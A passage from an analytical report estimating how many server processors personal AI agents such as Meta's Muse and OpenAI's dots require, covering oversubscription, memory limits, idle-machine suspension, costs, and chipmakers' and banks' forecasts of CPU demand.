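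New models can also offset the extra speed by generating more tokens. If one generates twice as many for the errand, inference takes 60 seconds again and the tools' share falls back to 40%.

Idle time is a problem when a GPU serves only a few agents, but with enough of them it rarely runs out of requests. Chip companies sometimes argue that expensive GPUs stand idle while agents use their tools, and Eibschitz Segal cites an estimate that, for agents that execute code, GPUs do useful work only 50–60% of the time. But when Park and colleagues had 32 agents share one GPU, its memory for ongoing requests was up to 97% full, and the slowest 5% of requests waited at least 7.9 seconds. Adding CPUs to that system would have made the queue for the GPU longer.

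## How many processors would millions of agents need, and at what cost?

Ten million Muse machines running at once would need about 78,000 of the AMD processors that users have found them running on, and ten million dots would need about 588,000 processors. Both figures assume that no two machines share a thread. Muse probably needs far fewer, because about four million people a week were using it in early October, and few of their agents are working at any moment. How many fewer depends mostly on how soon Meta switches off idle machines.

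### The basic estimate

The calculation needs four numbers:

processors = machines running at once × vCPUs per machine ÷ (threads per processor × oversubscription)

Oversubscription here is the number of vCPUs that the operator promises for each thread, so a value of 1 means none. The Muse chip has 256 threads, according to Roach. It fits 128 machines with two vCPUs each, so 10 million machines need 78,125 processors. The 80-core chip that HardverFokusz.hu names for dots has 160 threads. It fits 17 machines with nine vCPUs each, with seven threads left over, so 10 million machines need 588,235 processors.

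The number of processors needed roughly doubles if each vCPU is a whole physical core instead of a thread, and falls to a tenth if only one machine in ten is running.

| Machine | A vCPU is | Machines per processor | Processors for 10 million running | Processors for 1 million running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse | A thread | 128 | 78,125 | 7,813 |
| Muse | A core | 64 | 156,250 | 15,625 |
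| Dots | A thread | 17 | 588,235 | 58,824 |
| Dots | A core | 8 | 1,250,000 | 125,000 |

A dot reports nine vCPUs, but OpenAI may reserve fewer for it. The sandboxes OpenAI rents to developers have one, two or four vCPUs, with two as the default. Nine could be the most a dot can use when the server is quiet. If OpenAI reserved two vCPUs for each dot, 80 dots would fit on the same chip, and ten million would need 125,000 processors.

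Newer chips lower the count too. The largest in AMD's newest generation, Venice, has 512 threads, according to AMD (2026), which is enough for 256 Muse machines or 56 dots. Ten million Muse machines would then need about 39,000 processors, and ten million dots about 179,000. However, Intel's newest server chip no longer runs two threads per core, according to *CPUs are the Bottleneck*, an essay by the investor cruciblecapital about a start-up called VERS. For such a chip, the formula uses the number of cores, and each vCPU does more work because it has a core to itself.

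Even this many chips would take up little space. AMD fits more than 27,000 Turin-generation cores in one liquid-cooled rack. Ten million Muse machines with two threads each would occupy ten million cores, or about 370 racks. A rack that dense presumably uses Turin's 192-core chips. With the 128-core chips that Muse runs on, the machines would need about 560 racks, which could fit in one large data centre.

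Meta already owns far more than the 78,000 processors that ten million Muse machines would need. AMD reports that Meta has deployed "millions of EPYC CPUs" over several generations. If that means at least two million, 78,000 is at most 4% of them. If the industry ships about 20 million server CPUs a year (a rough assumption, not a market researcher's count), ten million Muse machines would need 0.4% of a year's shipments and ten million dots would need 2.9%. These are one-off purchases, after which only growth and the replacement of old servers require more chips.

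The estimate probably leaves out the processors that run the browser. Vellum lists a Chromium browser among the contents of a Muse machine, but XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), which draws on Meta's technical description, places the browser in a separate virtual environment. Rohan Adwankar, a user who examined the machine, also saw it connect to another VM for browsing. Meta's own description is the better evidence, so the two vCPUs probably cover only files, code and coordination. If the browser's machine also had two vCPUs and ran whenever the user's machine did, ten million agents would need 156,250 processors rather than 78,125. Meta more likely starts the browser's machine only when an agent needs a web page.

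XenoSpectrum warns against calculating server numbers from vCPUs and user counts at all, because not every machine runs at once and vCPUs can share a thread. That is a good reason not to use 78,000 as a forecast, but it is a weaker objection to the formula, which has a term for each of these factors. The formula still needs reasonable values for those terms.

### Switching idle machines off

An operator that suspends idle machines needs fewer processors. In the earlier example, restoring 8 GB took four seconds, and saving it takes about as long.

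The benefit of suspending a machine depends heavily on how long the operator waits before doing it. The agent that checks a booking page every ten minutes needs five seconds for each check. If Meta suspends the machine as soon as the check ends, the machine is on for 13 of every 600 seconds (four to restore, five to check and four to save), or about 2% of the time. If Meta leaves it on for another five minutes in case the user sends a message, it is on for 313 seconds, or 52% of the time. The second policy uses 24 times as much machine time for the same work.

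Suspension also requires a program outside the VM to wake it when a scheduled job is due or a message or email arrives. Muse's scheduled jobs run on cron, which can't start anything while the VM is suspended. One small service can wake many thousands of VMs, since it only has to keep a list of times and listen for events.

Companies that sell machines for agents claim much faster restores than four seconds. Blaxel advertises that it can resume a suspended machine in 25 milliseconds, with its files, memory and running programs intact, and that customers pay nothing for active computing while an agent waits. Copying 8 GB in 25 milliseconds would require 320 GB a second, far more than an ordinary storage drive can deliver. So Blaxel's machines either have much less memory in use, or they start before all of it has loaded and fetch the rest as programs need it. In the second case, the agent may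 run slowly for the first few seconds, and Blaxel's 25-millisecond figure doesn't include that period.

Deleting idle machines would be cheaper than saving their memory. According to XenoSpectrum, Adwankar found that Meta already replaces the whole VM when it updates the system, then attaches the user's storage to the new one. Meta could likewise delete a machine that has been idle for a week, keep the files and start a fresh machine when the user returns. Any program still running would be lost, and starting a machine takes longer than restoring one, but Meta would need no space for saved memory. If nine million of ten million machines were suspended with 8 GB each, their saved memory would take up to 72 million GB of storage.

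Nobody outside Meta has shown whether or how often it suspends Muse machines. One could test this by running a small program that writes the time to a file every second. Gaps in the file would show when the machine was suspended.

### How many machines can share a thread?

When Park and colleagues ran OpenClaw and Hermes, the CPU was idle more than 80% of the time, so machines that are on can still share threads. According to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*, Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, so its CPU use may well be similar.

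In a simple model of this sharing, each Muse machine needs both of its threads 20% of the time and is otherwise idle. The processor's 256 threads can serve 128 busy machines at once. If it hosts 512 machines, an oversubscription of 4, an average of 102 are busy. If they are busy independently of each other, the standard deviation is about 9 (the square root of 512 × 0.2 × 0.8), and more than 128 are busy well under 1% of the time. When that happens, some agents take slightly longer. At this ratio, ten million machines would need about 19,500 processors.

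But with 640 machines, an oversubscription of 5, the average is exactly 128 and the processor is overloaded about half the time.

Whether the machines are independent matters more than the exact percentage. Muse launched only in the United States, so its users are awake at roughly the same hours. Many will also ask for a summary or a price check at a round time such as six in the morning. If half of the 512 machines on a processor start a job at exactly six, 256 are busy, twice as many as the processor can serve, although the average over the day may be very low. An operator can spread such jobs over a few minutes, since few users mind whether a flight check runs at 6:00 or 6:04, but it can't delay requests from people who are waiting for an answer.

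The 20% average is probably too high for most Muse machines, because Park and colleagues measured agents that always had a task. A machine that stays on between tasks uses almost no processor time. If the average is 5% instead, the same method allows an oversubscription of well over 10.

Sandboxes that share a processor can also slow each other down. Chang and others found this even in tests with enough cores for every sandbox, so an operator that oversubscribes should expect some slowdown even when the processor isn't full.

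### Memory runs out first

Without oversubscription, each processor runs 128 Muse machines, which need about 1 TB of memory at 8 GB each. With an oversubscription of 4, it runs 512 machines, which need about 4 TB. If the server has less memory than that, memory limits the number of machines, not the thread count.

Turin chips have 12 memory channels, which connect the processor to its memory modules. With one 64 GB module on each channel, a processor has 768 GB, enough for 96 Muse machines. That would leave a quarter of its threads without a machine to run. Using larger modules, or two on each channel, solves this but adds to the cost of the server.

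The table compares the two limits for each kind of machine, with one 64 GB module per channel and no thread shared.

| Machine and processor | Memory | Machines that the threads allow | Machines that the memory allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse on a 128-core Turin chip | 768 GB | 128 | 96 |
| Muse on a 256-core Venice chip | 1,024 GB | 256 | 128 |
| Dots on an 80-core Zen 4 chip | 768 GB | 17 | 78 |

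Venice has twice as many threads as the Muse chip but only 16 memory channels, so replacing Turin with Venice would raise the number of Muse machines per processor by only a third with these modules. Filling all of Venice's threads would require 128 GB modules.

Dots have the opposite problem. At 9.73 GB each, 17 of them use only 165 GB, leaving most of the memory empty. If OpenAI filled the memory with 78 dots, it would be allocating 702 vCPUs to 160 threads, an oversubscription ratio of 4.4. That is close to what the simple model allows for agents that are busy 20% of the time. Oversubscription would be a sensible reason to give a dot nine vCPUs and so little memory, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI does it. At 78 dots per processor, ten million dots would need about 128,000 processors instead of 588,000.

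The 8 GB of memory in a Muse machine is also an upper limit. XenoSpectrum reports that in Adwankar's machine, memory that programs weren't using went back to the server, which could use it for other machines. If the average machine used 3 GB, a processor with 768 GB could hold 256 machines. Threads would then be oversubscribed by a factor of 2 and memory by a factor of about 2.7.

Oversubscribing memory, or allocating more than a server has, is riskier than oversubscribing threads. Machines that need the same thread take turns and all slow down a bit, but when memory runs out, the server has to move some of its contents to much slower storage, suspend a machine, or stop a program. Operators are therefore likely to oversubscribe memory less than threads, and for an agent like Muse, memory will usually limit how many machines fit on a processor.

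### Shared copies and lighter isolation

Every Muse machine starts with the same operating system and agent software, so a server can keep one copy in memory for all its machines to share. Each machine gets a private copy of a piece of memory only when it changes that piece, a technique called copy-on-write.

VERS, the start-up in cruciblecapital's essay, builds on this. Its software can fork a running machine, creating a second one in the same state, and stores only the differences between the two. It can also save a machine's state and resume from it later. In the company's internal tests, a fork took a few hundred microseconds. If outside tests confirm the results, cruciblecapital estimates that one CPU could serve about 100 times as many agents as it could with a full VM in memory for each.

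That figure is very unlikely to hold for personal agents. To fit 100 machines into the space of one 8 GB machine, each could differ from the others by only 80 MB on average. Two people's agents have different files, programs and open pages, and a browser with a few pages open can easily take up several times that much. Processor time is also a limit, because 12,800 machines (100 times 128) sharing 256 threads could each use only 2% of a thread on average. The method suits training much better, where thousands of short attempts at the same task start from an identical machine. The essay names training environments as the first market for VERS.

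Lighter isolation also saves memory, because containers on one server share a single copy of the operating system, while each VM runs its own. MyClaw's *Simple, Transparent Pricing*, a price list for hosted personal agents, offers each customer a container. gVisor, which Tencent uses, is a compromise between containers and VMs.

Using containers instead of VMs saves a large share of the memory in a sandbox that runs a ten-line script, because the operating system can take more memory than the script. It saves little on a machine like Muse's, because the agent's software and data need the same memory either way. Muse already runs in a container inside its VM, and the VM separates one user's passwords and emails from another's. Removing the VM would take away Meta's strongest boundary between users and save perhaps a small fraction of 8 GB.

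### How many people use Muse and dots?

The number of machines running at once has the widest range of any term in the formula, and it depends first on how many people use the product. Muse had more than five million downloads by 1 October (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*). More than three million people gave the agent at least one prompt a week, and more than four million used it in some way (The Information, *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*). The three million figure comes from Meta's internal data.

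The larger of the two weekly figures is better for estimating how many processors are needed, because an agent that sends a summary every morning uses its machine even if its owner only reads the summary. The machines of people who have stopped using Muse may also matter if they still have scheduled jobs.

Muse passed ten million US downloads within 40 days of its launch, according to estimates from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower reported in EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Only 11 other apps had done so. But only 30% of new US users were still using it after seven days. Applying that share to all 10.2 million downloads would give about three million people, not counting anyone who uses Muse only on the web or in WhatsApp.

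Meta also promoted the app heavily. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 23% of Meta's advertising spending in September and 39% in the first part of October. Some people who downloaded it were probably just curious, so ten million downloads do not mean ten million machines.

The extension of dots to the Plus plan in December made many more people eligible to use them, but how many people do is less clear. Each million dots running at once would need about 59,000 processors without oversubscription, more than seven times as many as a million Muse machines. Dots could therefore require more chips than Muse even if they were much less popular.

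Muse's free allowance of 100 million tokens a week roughly indicates how much its users' agents can work. In the GitHub Copilot data that Liu and colleagues analyzed, the median call sent the model 68,000 tokens. If Muse's calls are about as long, and Meta counts every token the model receives, the allowance covers around 1,470 calls a week. If each call and the tool call that follows take ten seconds together, that is about four hours of work a week. Coding agents may use longer prompts than personal agents, so four hours could be too low. A program the agent has written can also run for days without using tokens.

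These assumptions give two very different answers for Muse's four million weekly users:

- **Machines that are on only while the agent works.** If everyone used the full allowance, about 97,000 machines would be on at an average moment. They would need about 760 processors, or perhaps 2,300 if the busiest hour is three times the average.
- **Machines that are always on.** All four million would need 31,250 processors.

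Neither is negligible, but the first is too small to notice in AMD's sales, and even the second is less than 2% of Meta's processors if Meta has two million.

Websites can also limit how much people use agents. Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September, so people could no longer count on it for one of the most obvious tasks, buying from the largest online shop in the United States. A blocked agent uses very little processor time on that site, though it might use more elsewhere if it searches other shops for the same product. The larger effect is probably that users have less reason to keep an agent that can't finish its tasks. Resy's threat to delete accounts has the same effect on restaurant bookings.

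### What a machine costs, and how long it can stay on

Meta offers Muse free, or for $20 or $100 a month, according to Axios. The closest retail price for such a machine is from MyClaw, which in April 2026 charged $799 a year (about $67 a month) for a personal agent that runs around the clock with 8 vCPUs and 16 GB of memory.

A Muse machine has a quarter of those vCPUs and half of the memory. It would cost about $17 a month if the price scaled with vCPUs, or about $33 if it scaled with memory. The higher figure is probably fairer, since memory is usually the tighter limit for a machine like Muse's. In a headline listed among XenoSpectrum's sources, the site Stark Insider calls Muse a "$0 AI Agent Running on a $40 Server", which is close to the $33 estimate if $40 is a monthly price.

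At these prices, keeping a machine on all month uses most or all of a $20 subscription, before counting the cost of running the model. The $100 plan easily covers the machine, while the free plan brings in no revenue to pay for it.

Meta pays less than retail because it runs its own servers and doesn't pay another company's profit. Suppose that a server with one processor and 1 TB of memory costs $40,000 and lasts four years. If it hosts 128 machines, the hardware costs about $6.50 per machine per month. That excludes electricity, buildings, staff, the browser's machine and the GPUs. The servers for ten million machines that are always on would cost about $3.1 billion. If one in ten ran at a time, they would cost about $310 million, plus storage for the rest.

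The retail prices also give a rough budget for how long each machine can stay on. At $17 to $33 a month, an hour costs between 2.3 and 4.6 cents. If Meta spent a quarter of each subscription on the user's machine, the budget would look like this:

| Plan | Budget for the machine | Time it can stay on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 a month | $5 | 3.6 to 7.2 hours a day |
| $100 a month | $25 | 18 hours a day to all the time |

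Spending a quarter of the subscription fee on the machine is only a guess, and running the model may well cost more than the remaining three quarters. At Meta's own costs, the same money would keep a machine on several times longer, perhaps all day for a $20 subscriber.

Sellers of similar machines have already adapted their prices to agents that are idle most of the day. Orgo, which rents out computers for agents, gives an 8 GB machine two vCPUs, the same as Muse has, and runs computers on its free accounts by the hour. Blaxel offers to charge nothing for computing while an agent waits.

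Free users are the difficult case. If all four million weekly users were on the free plan, leaving their machines on all the time would cost $67 million to $133 million a month at retail prices. Running each machine for an hour a day would cost about $3 million to $6 million a month. Meta can afford either, and may choose to pay more than necessary while it tries to win users. But the cheaper policy gives most people nearly the same service, apart from a wait of a few seconds when the machine wakes up. It also needs only about one twenty-fourth as many processors if use is spread evenly over the day.

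## What do the forecasts of a CPU boom rest on?

Muse's current users need few processors, but chipmakers and banks expect spending on server CPUs to grow roughly six- to tenfold between 2025 and 2030, largely because of agents. They assume spending on AI data centres will keep rising very fast and agents will need more CPUs for each GPU. The assumption about agents comes mostly from chip executives and experts who spoke to banks. Few forecasters start from the processor time agents use.

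### From $60 billion to $220 billion in eight months

In November 2025, AMD expected the server CPU market to grow by 18% a year and reach about $60 billion in 2030. In May 2026, it raised its forecast to growth of more than 35% a year and a market of more than $120 billion in 2030, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AMD CEO Lisa Su Says CPUs Will Match GPUs 1-to-1* (2026). By July, the forecast for 2030 was around $220 billion, according to Digital Citizen's *AMD Says It Now Holds 46% of Data Centre CPU Revenue*. GamesBeat's *AI accelerator market will grow 45% CAGR to $1.4T by 2030*, a report on a speech by AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, gives $200 billion instead, with growth of 50% a year.

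All of these forecasts are consistent with AMD's estimate that the market was worth about $26 billion in 2025. Over five years, a market of that size would grow to $59 billion at 18% a year, $117 billion at 35% and $197 billion at 50%. Reaching $220 billion would take about 53% a year. AMD therefore raised its forecast almost entirely by raising the growth rate. Because growth compounds, changing the rate by a few percentage points can change the forecast by tens of billions of dollars.

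Banks have published similar forecasts. Zafar reports in *Arm and AMD Poised to Eat Intel's Lunch in Agentic AI Era* that UBS expects $170 billion in 2030. Citi's forecast is the highest, at $300 billion. It comes from a 6 October note about Muse, which 龙 summarized in *Meta Muse对GPU和CPU意味着什么？* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

| Forecaster | Date | Market in 2025 | Market in 2030 | Growth per year |
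| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD | November 2025 | Not stated | About $60 billion | 18% |
| AMD | May 2026 | Not stated | Over $120 billion | Over 35% |
| AMD | July 2026 | About $26 billion | About $220 billion | About 53% |
| UBS | 2026 | $30 billion | $170 billion | About 41% |
| Citi | October 2026 | $29 billion | $300 billion | 60% |

AMD's figure covers every kind of server CPU, including those in ordinary web and database servers. Su expects servers for agents to make up more than half of the 2030 market, according to FactSet. If they make up half, the other $110 billion is more than four times the whole 2025 market. FactSet notes that sales for ordinary servers have historically grown at high single-digit rates. Even if all $26 billion of 2025 sales were for ordinary servers, growth of 9% a year would bring them to only $40 billion by 2030. Host CPUs, whose sales follow those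 of GPUs, would have to account for the remaining $70 billion.

Citi's forecast also depends on growth in sales of other CPUs. Citi expects sales of CPUs for agents to grow by 247% a year and reach $156 billion, or 52% of the market. These figures imply sales of only about $300 million in 2025. The rest of the market would have to grow fivefold, to $144 billion.

AMD's CPU forecast depends heavily on its forecast for AI accelerators, the category of chip that includes GPUs. In July, AMD expected the accelerator market to grow from about $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030. Over the same period, CPU spending would rise only from 13% to 16% of accelerator spending. If it stayed at 13%, the CPU market would still reach $182 billion. GamesBeat reports that Su's previous estimate for accelerators was $500 billion. With CPU spending at 16% of that, the CPU market would be about $79 billion.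 This is a rough test, because sales for ordinary servers don't depend on GPUs, but it suggests that a slowdown in AI construction would put the forecast further off than a small error in the CPU-to-GPU ratio would.

### What FactSet adds

FactSet's August article assesses what a "claimed $200bn+ CPU market opportunity" would mean for the industry. It puts the 2025 market at $30–35 billion and growth at more than 45% a year. These numbers come from company announcements, so they don't independently confirm AMD's forecast. The article's reporting on prices and competition is more useful.

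Traditional server CPUs cost between $500 and $3,000, according to FactSet. The chip designer Arm expects the next generation of AI CPUs with many cores to cost $3,000 to $5,000, while AMD and Intel list their flagship chips at $13,000 to $14,000. At $4,000 each, $220 billion would buy 55 million processors. At $13,500, it would buy 16 million, fewer than the roughly 20 million annual industry shipments assumed in the earlier estimate for Muse. Large customers usually pay less than the list price, so 16 million is probably too low. But a market can grow eightfold in dollars while the number of chips grows much less, and Intel's recent growth has come mainly from higher prices.

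FactSet also describes two things that could hold back sales. First, Amazon, Microsoft and Google design CPUs for their own data centres, and each one they use instead of buying a chip shrinks the market for other sellers. Second, FactSet expects new chips from several companies to ease the shortage in late 2026 and 2027. If they do, prices may fall, and a forecast that assumes high prices would be too high even if it is right about the number of chips sold.

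### Why the ratios are hard to compare

The familiar CPU-to-GPU ratios of 1:8 and 1:4 describe a single server, often one with eight GPUs and one or two host CPUs. AMD CEO Lisa Su says the old ratio was mainly about host CPUs. She says the industry is moving towards 1:1 and that CPUs may eventually outnumber GPUs, but TweakTown's *AMD CEO Lisa Su backs CPUs in Agentic AI debate* also quotes her as saying "it's very hard to call exactly".

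AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026) explains to customers that the new CPUs are mostly agent-side ones in separate racks. A move in the CPU-to-GPU ratio from 1:4 to 1:1 is therefore partly a real increase in CPUs and partly a change in which CPUs are counted. The old ratio left out the many CPUs that companies have always had in web and database servers.

Arm avoids counting GPUs altogether. It estimates that a traditional AI data centre needs about 30 million CPU cores per gigawatt of power and that one for agents will need 120 million, according to TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance*. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects a ratio of between 1:1 and 1:2. The main figures in circulation are:

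| Who | Date | Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD (Su) | May 2026 | From 1:4 or 1:8 towards 1:1 or more | Processors per GPU, at first mainly host CPUs |
| FactSet | August 2026 | From 1:8 towards 1:4, and eventually 1:1 to 1:2 | Host processors per GPU only |
| Citi | October 2026 | 1:8 for training, 1:4 for inference, 1:1 or more for agents | Processors per GPU |
| UBS | 2026 | Three to five times as many | Cores per GPU, and also cores per user |
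| Arm | 2026 | From 30 million to 120 million | Cores per gigawatt |

The ratio of CPUs to GPUs depends on what counts as a GPU, even for identical hardware. Nvidia's GB200 board has one Grace CPU and two GPU packages, each containing two GPU chips that work as one. The board therefore has one CPU for every two GPUs if we count packages, or for every four if we count chips. If we count packages, the board already has the 1:2 ratio that FactSet describes as a possible future for host CPUs, whether or not it runs agents.

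Citi estimates that one GPU of this class can serve about 500 Muse users, so the board's two packages could serve about 1,000. If every user's machine is on and has two threads, the machines need about 2,000 threads, or eight of the 128-core chips that Roach reported Muse was running on.

| CPUs counted as | Board alone, per GPU package | Board alone, per GPU chip | With Muse machines, per GPU package | With Muse machines, per GPU chip |
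| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processors | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Cores | 36 | 18 | 548 | 274 |
| Threads | 36 | 18 | 1,060 | 530 |

Adding the Muse machines raises the ratio 9-fold when counted in processors, 15-fold in cores and 29-fold in threads. If Meta used AMD's newer 256-core chips, it would need only four, and the ratio would fall to 2.5 processors per package, although the agents would have as many threads as before. Because the number of cores per chip keeps rising, a ratio in processors is a poor guide over several years.

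The agent's machine matters just as much. If each of OpenAI's GPUs also served 500 users and no dots shared a thread, the dots' machines would need about 29 of the 80-core chips per GPU, compared with four of Muse's chips.

### More agents, longer jobs and more tools

The forecasters argue that several kinds of growth will multiply each other. *传媒行业海外AI瓶颈之二* (于, 2026), a note from the Chinese broker Huafu Securities, lists three for Muse: browsers and coding tools add computation, tasks that run side by side raise the peak load, and background work keeps machines in use for longer. The note presents these as deductions from Meta's description of the machines, and they are reasonable.

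Each person will probably have more agents too. Huxiu expects billions of agents to work in the cloud, with many for each user. It points out that Anthropic made the cloud the default for its office agent, Cowork, in July 2026. In September, Anthropic rebuilt a feature of Claude Code so that every subtask gets its own cloud virtual machine, which means one user with one project can occupy several at once. AMD says a single request, such as planning a trip, can create dozens of tasks for CPUs because subagents start further subagents.

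*Can the CPU Market Meet Agentic AI Demand?* (Burke, 2026) attributes part of the CPU shortage to reinforcement learning, which trains models through repeated attempts. Tencent runs its sandboxes for this kind of training. By November 2026, Su was calling personal and business agents "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud" (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*).

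If three times as many people use agents, their agents work twice as long each day, and each hour of work involves twice as much computation by tools, CPU work rises twelvefold. GPU work rises sixfold, because more agents and longer hours also require more runs of the model, so the CPU-to-GPU ratio only doubles. More users and longer hours therefore support a forecast of a larger CPU market, but only heavier use of tools supports a forecast of a higher ratio.

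Citi estimates that a chatbot user needs 12.5–25% of the GPU capacity that a Muse user needs, so someone who switches to Muse uses four to eight times as much. For the ratio of CPUs to GPUs to also rise from 1:4 to 1:1, CPU capacity per person would have to increase 16- to 32-fold. This is more plausible than it sounds, because a chatbot user has only a small share of a host CPU and no machine of their own.

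UBS expects cores per user and cores per GPU to rise by the same factor of three to five, which is possible only if each GPU serves about as many users as before. If Citi is right that agents cut that number to between a quarter and an eighth, a three- to fivefold rise in cores per GPU would mean 12 to 40 times as many cores per user. Both banks expect agents to need more CPUs, but they seem to disagree about why. UBS also expects agents to move some work onto people's own computers, which would add nothing to server demand.

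### Who produced the numbers

AMD, Intel and Arm stand to gain from high forecasts. AMD told investors in November 2025 that it expected to take more than half of server CPU revenue, so a higher market forecast also implied higher AMD sales. Intel's white paper *The Rising CPU:GPU Ratio in AI Infrastructure* argues that inference needs more CPUs per GPU than training does, especially for agents. Intel was arguing for CPUs in AI long before personal agents existed. Shrout, who used to lead its data-centre marketing, recalls that customers were polite but dismissive, and he now thinks the argument was ahead of its time.

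Despite that history, the argument could still be right. Chipmakers discuss purchases with their largest customers years ahead, so they know things that outsiders don't. Their earlier forecasts were also too low by their own account. Kindig (2026), in *AMD, Nvidia, Arm, Intel*, writes that many of the largest companies admitted they had not foreseen how much agents would increase CPU demand. AMD also sells GPUs, so it has less reason than Intel to exaggerate the importance of CPUs relative to GPUs. Its forecast for accelerators is more than six times its forecast for CPUs.

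Sellers also make claims that imply lower demand. Intel says that one rack of its Xeon 6+ processors can run up to 150,000 agents, according to Futurum's *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon*. An AMD rack with 144 of its newest processors has nearly 74,000 threads, enough for about 37,000 Muse machines if none share a thread. Intel must be counting agents that share threads or are much lighter than Muse. At 150,000 agents per rack, one rack could run the agents of all the users that 300 GPUs serve.

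### Capacity and measured use

Citi built its GPU estimate from individual tasks. It assumes that a typical Muse user makes 4 simple requests and gives the agent 12 tasks a day, such as finding a restaurant, checking a calendar and drafting an invitation. Each task takes about eight model calls, and the model has to reread the growing conversation on each call. 龙's summary gives much less detail about Citi's 1:1 ratio for CPUs. It explains why agents use CPUs but doesn't derive the ratio from these tasks.

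We can make a rough attempt with the same numbers. If a tool call follows each of the 96 model calls in those 12 tasks, and each tool call uses five seconds of processor time (an illustrative figure), one user needs eight minutes of a single thread per day. Five hundred users need an average of 2.8 threads. If the peak is three times the average, they need about eight. How many processors that means for each GPU depends on how Meta manages its machines:

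| What Meta provides | Processors per GPU |
| --- | --- |
| Two threads for every user at all times | 3.9 |
| A machine that is on for ten minutes per request or task | 0.4 |
| Only the threads that are computing, with room for peaks | 0.03 |

The lowest figure is unrealistic because machines also need memory, and the middle one includes no allowance for peaks. But the highest is more than 100 times the lowest for the same amount of work. A forecaster who assumes 1:1 is guessing both what agents do and how cloud companies will manage idle machines.

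The other common way to estimate CPU demand is to look at how long GPUs sit idle. Bajarin (2026), in *Secret Agent CPU*, estimates from a model that GPUs are idle for about 12–22% of inference time in agents' work, and argues that this calls for a new class of CPU. His estimate includes the time an agent spends waiting for a person's approval. The CPU is idle then too, so that part of the GPU idle time doesn't help estimate how many CPUs to buy.

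Sales records can't easily settle the question because it is hard to trace a CPU to its use. TrendForce's *All Eyes on CPU* reports that TSMC, which manufactures AMD's most advanced chips, leaves CPUs out of its AI revenue because it can't tell whether a given CPU will go into a personal computer or an AI data centre.

Forecasters can reasonably reply that measurements from 2026 are a poor guide to 2030. Current agents spend much of their time on short tasks, and websites block some of what people want them to do. Cloud companies also have to buy enough processors for the busiest hour, not the average one. These are good reasons to expect demand above today's measured use, but they don't make a ratio of 1:1 more likely than, say, 1:3.

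### When a higher ratio means fewer GPUs

A company with 100 CPUs and 400 GPUs has a CPU-to-GPU ratio of 1:4. If faster GPUs or a more efficient model let it do the same work with 200 GPUs, the ratio rises to 1:2 even though the company hasn't bought any CPUs.

When electricity is limited, adding CPUs can also mean having fewer GPUs. Arm's estimate is per gigawatt, so CPUs and GPUs share a fixed amount of power. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a CPU core draws 3 watts and a GPU draws 2,000 watts, including its share of the other equipment. In one gigawatt, 30 million cores use 90 megawatts and leave enough power for 455,000 GPUs, while 120 million cores use 360 megawatts and leave enough for 320,000. The number of cores quadruples, but the number of cores per GPU rises 5.7-fold, from 66 to 375. Multiplying the new ratio by the old number of GPUs would therefore give 171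 million cores instead of 120 million.

Su argues that CPUs for agents are "largely additive", meaning customers will buy them without cutting their spending on GPUs. AMD's forecast of sevenfold growth in accelerator spending fits this view. But a data centre that already uses all its power can't add CPUs without giving up GPUs, so customers would have to build more data centres to house the extra CPUs.

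## Do sales, prices and deliveries show the demand?

In the third quarter of 2026, AMD's revenue from server chips more than doubled from a year earlier, and Intel's data-centre revenue rose 78%. Both companies also say they cannot meet demand. The sales are good evidence that demand has risen. Unfilled orders are weaker evidence, because buyers who fear a shortage may order more than they need.

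### Results in 2026

All figures in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Quarter of 2026 | AMD, total revenue | AMD, data centre | Intel, total revenue | Intel's forecast of its total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10.3 | Over 5.3 | 13.6 | 11.7–12.7 |
| Second | 11.5 | 6.7 | 16.1 | 13.8–14.8 |
| Third | 13.4 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 15.8–16.8 |
| Fourth | About 17 (forecast) | About 12 (estimate) | Not yet reported | 15–16 |

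In its first-quarter release, AMD (2026) called the data centre the main source of its growth. AMD (2026) reported in August that second-quarter data-centre revenue rose 107% from a year earlier to $6.7 billion, while total revenue rose 50%. In the third quarter, data-centre revenue rose 97% from a year earlier to a record $8.55 billion, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026).

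The year-over-year increase in data-centre revenue grew from $3.5 billion in the second quarter to $4.2 billion in the third, even though the percentage growth fell from 107% to 97%. The percentage fell because the third quarter was compared with a higher base. The percentages imply revenue of about $3.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $4.3 billion in the third.

The first-quarter data-centre figure is a lower limit. On AMD's November call, Lisa Su told analysts that the segment's quarterly growth had sped up throughout 2026, according to the translated transcript in 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). The segment grew 27% between the second and third quarters, so it must have grown by less than that between the first and second, which puts the first-quarter figure above $5.3 billion. The fourth-quarter estimate assumes that AMD's other businesses stay at their third-quarter level of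 $4.8 billion.

Intel's growth started later. Its data-centre revenue was $4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, down 1% on the year, according to HotHardware's *Intel Rides AI Wave To Strong Q3 Earnings*. A year later it was $7.3 billion, up 78%, which was Intel's fastest data-centre growth in 15 years, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). The $3.2 billion increase was larger than the increase in Intel's total revenue, which rose 21% from the $13.7 billion that Intel (2025) reported a year earlier.

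Intel seems to have underestimated its sales in the first half of 2026. Revenue was above the top of its forecast range by $0.9 billion in the first quarter and $1.3 billion in the second. Third-quarter revenue was within the range, and Intel expects the fourth quarter to be lower.

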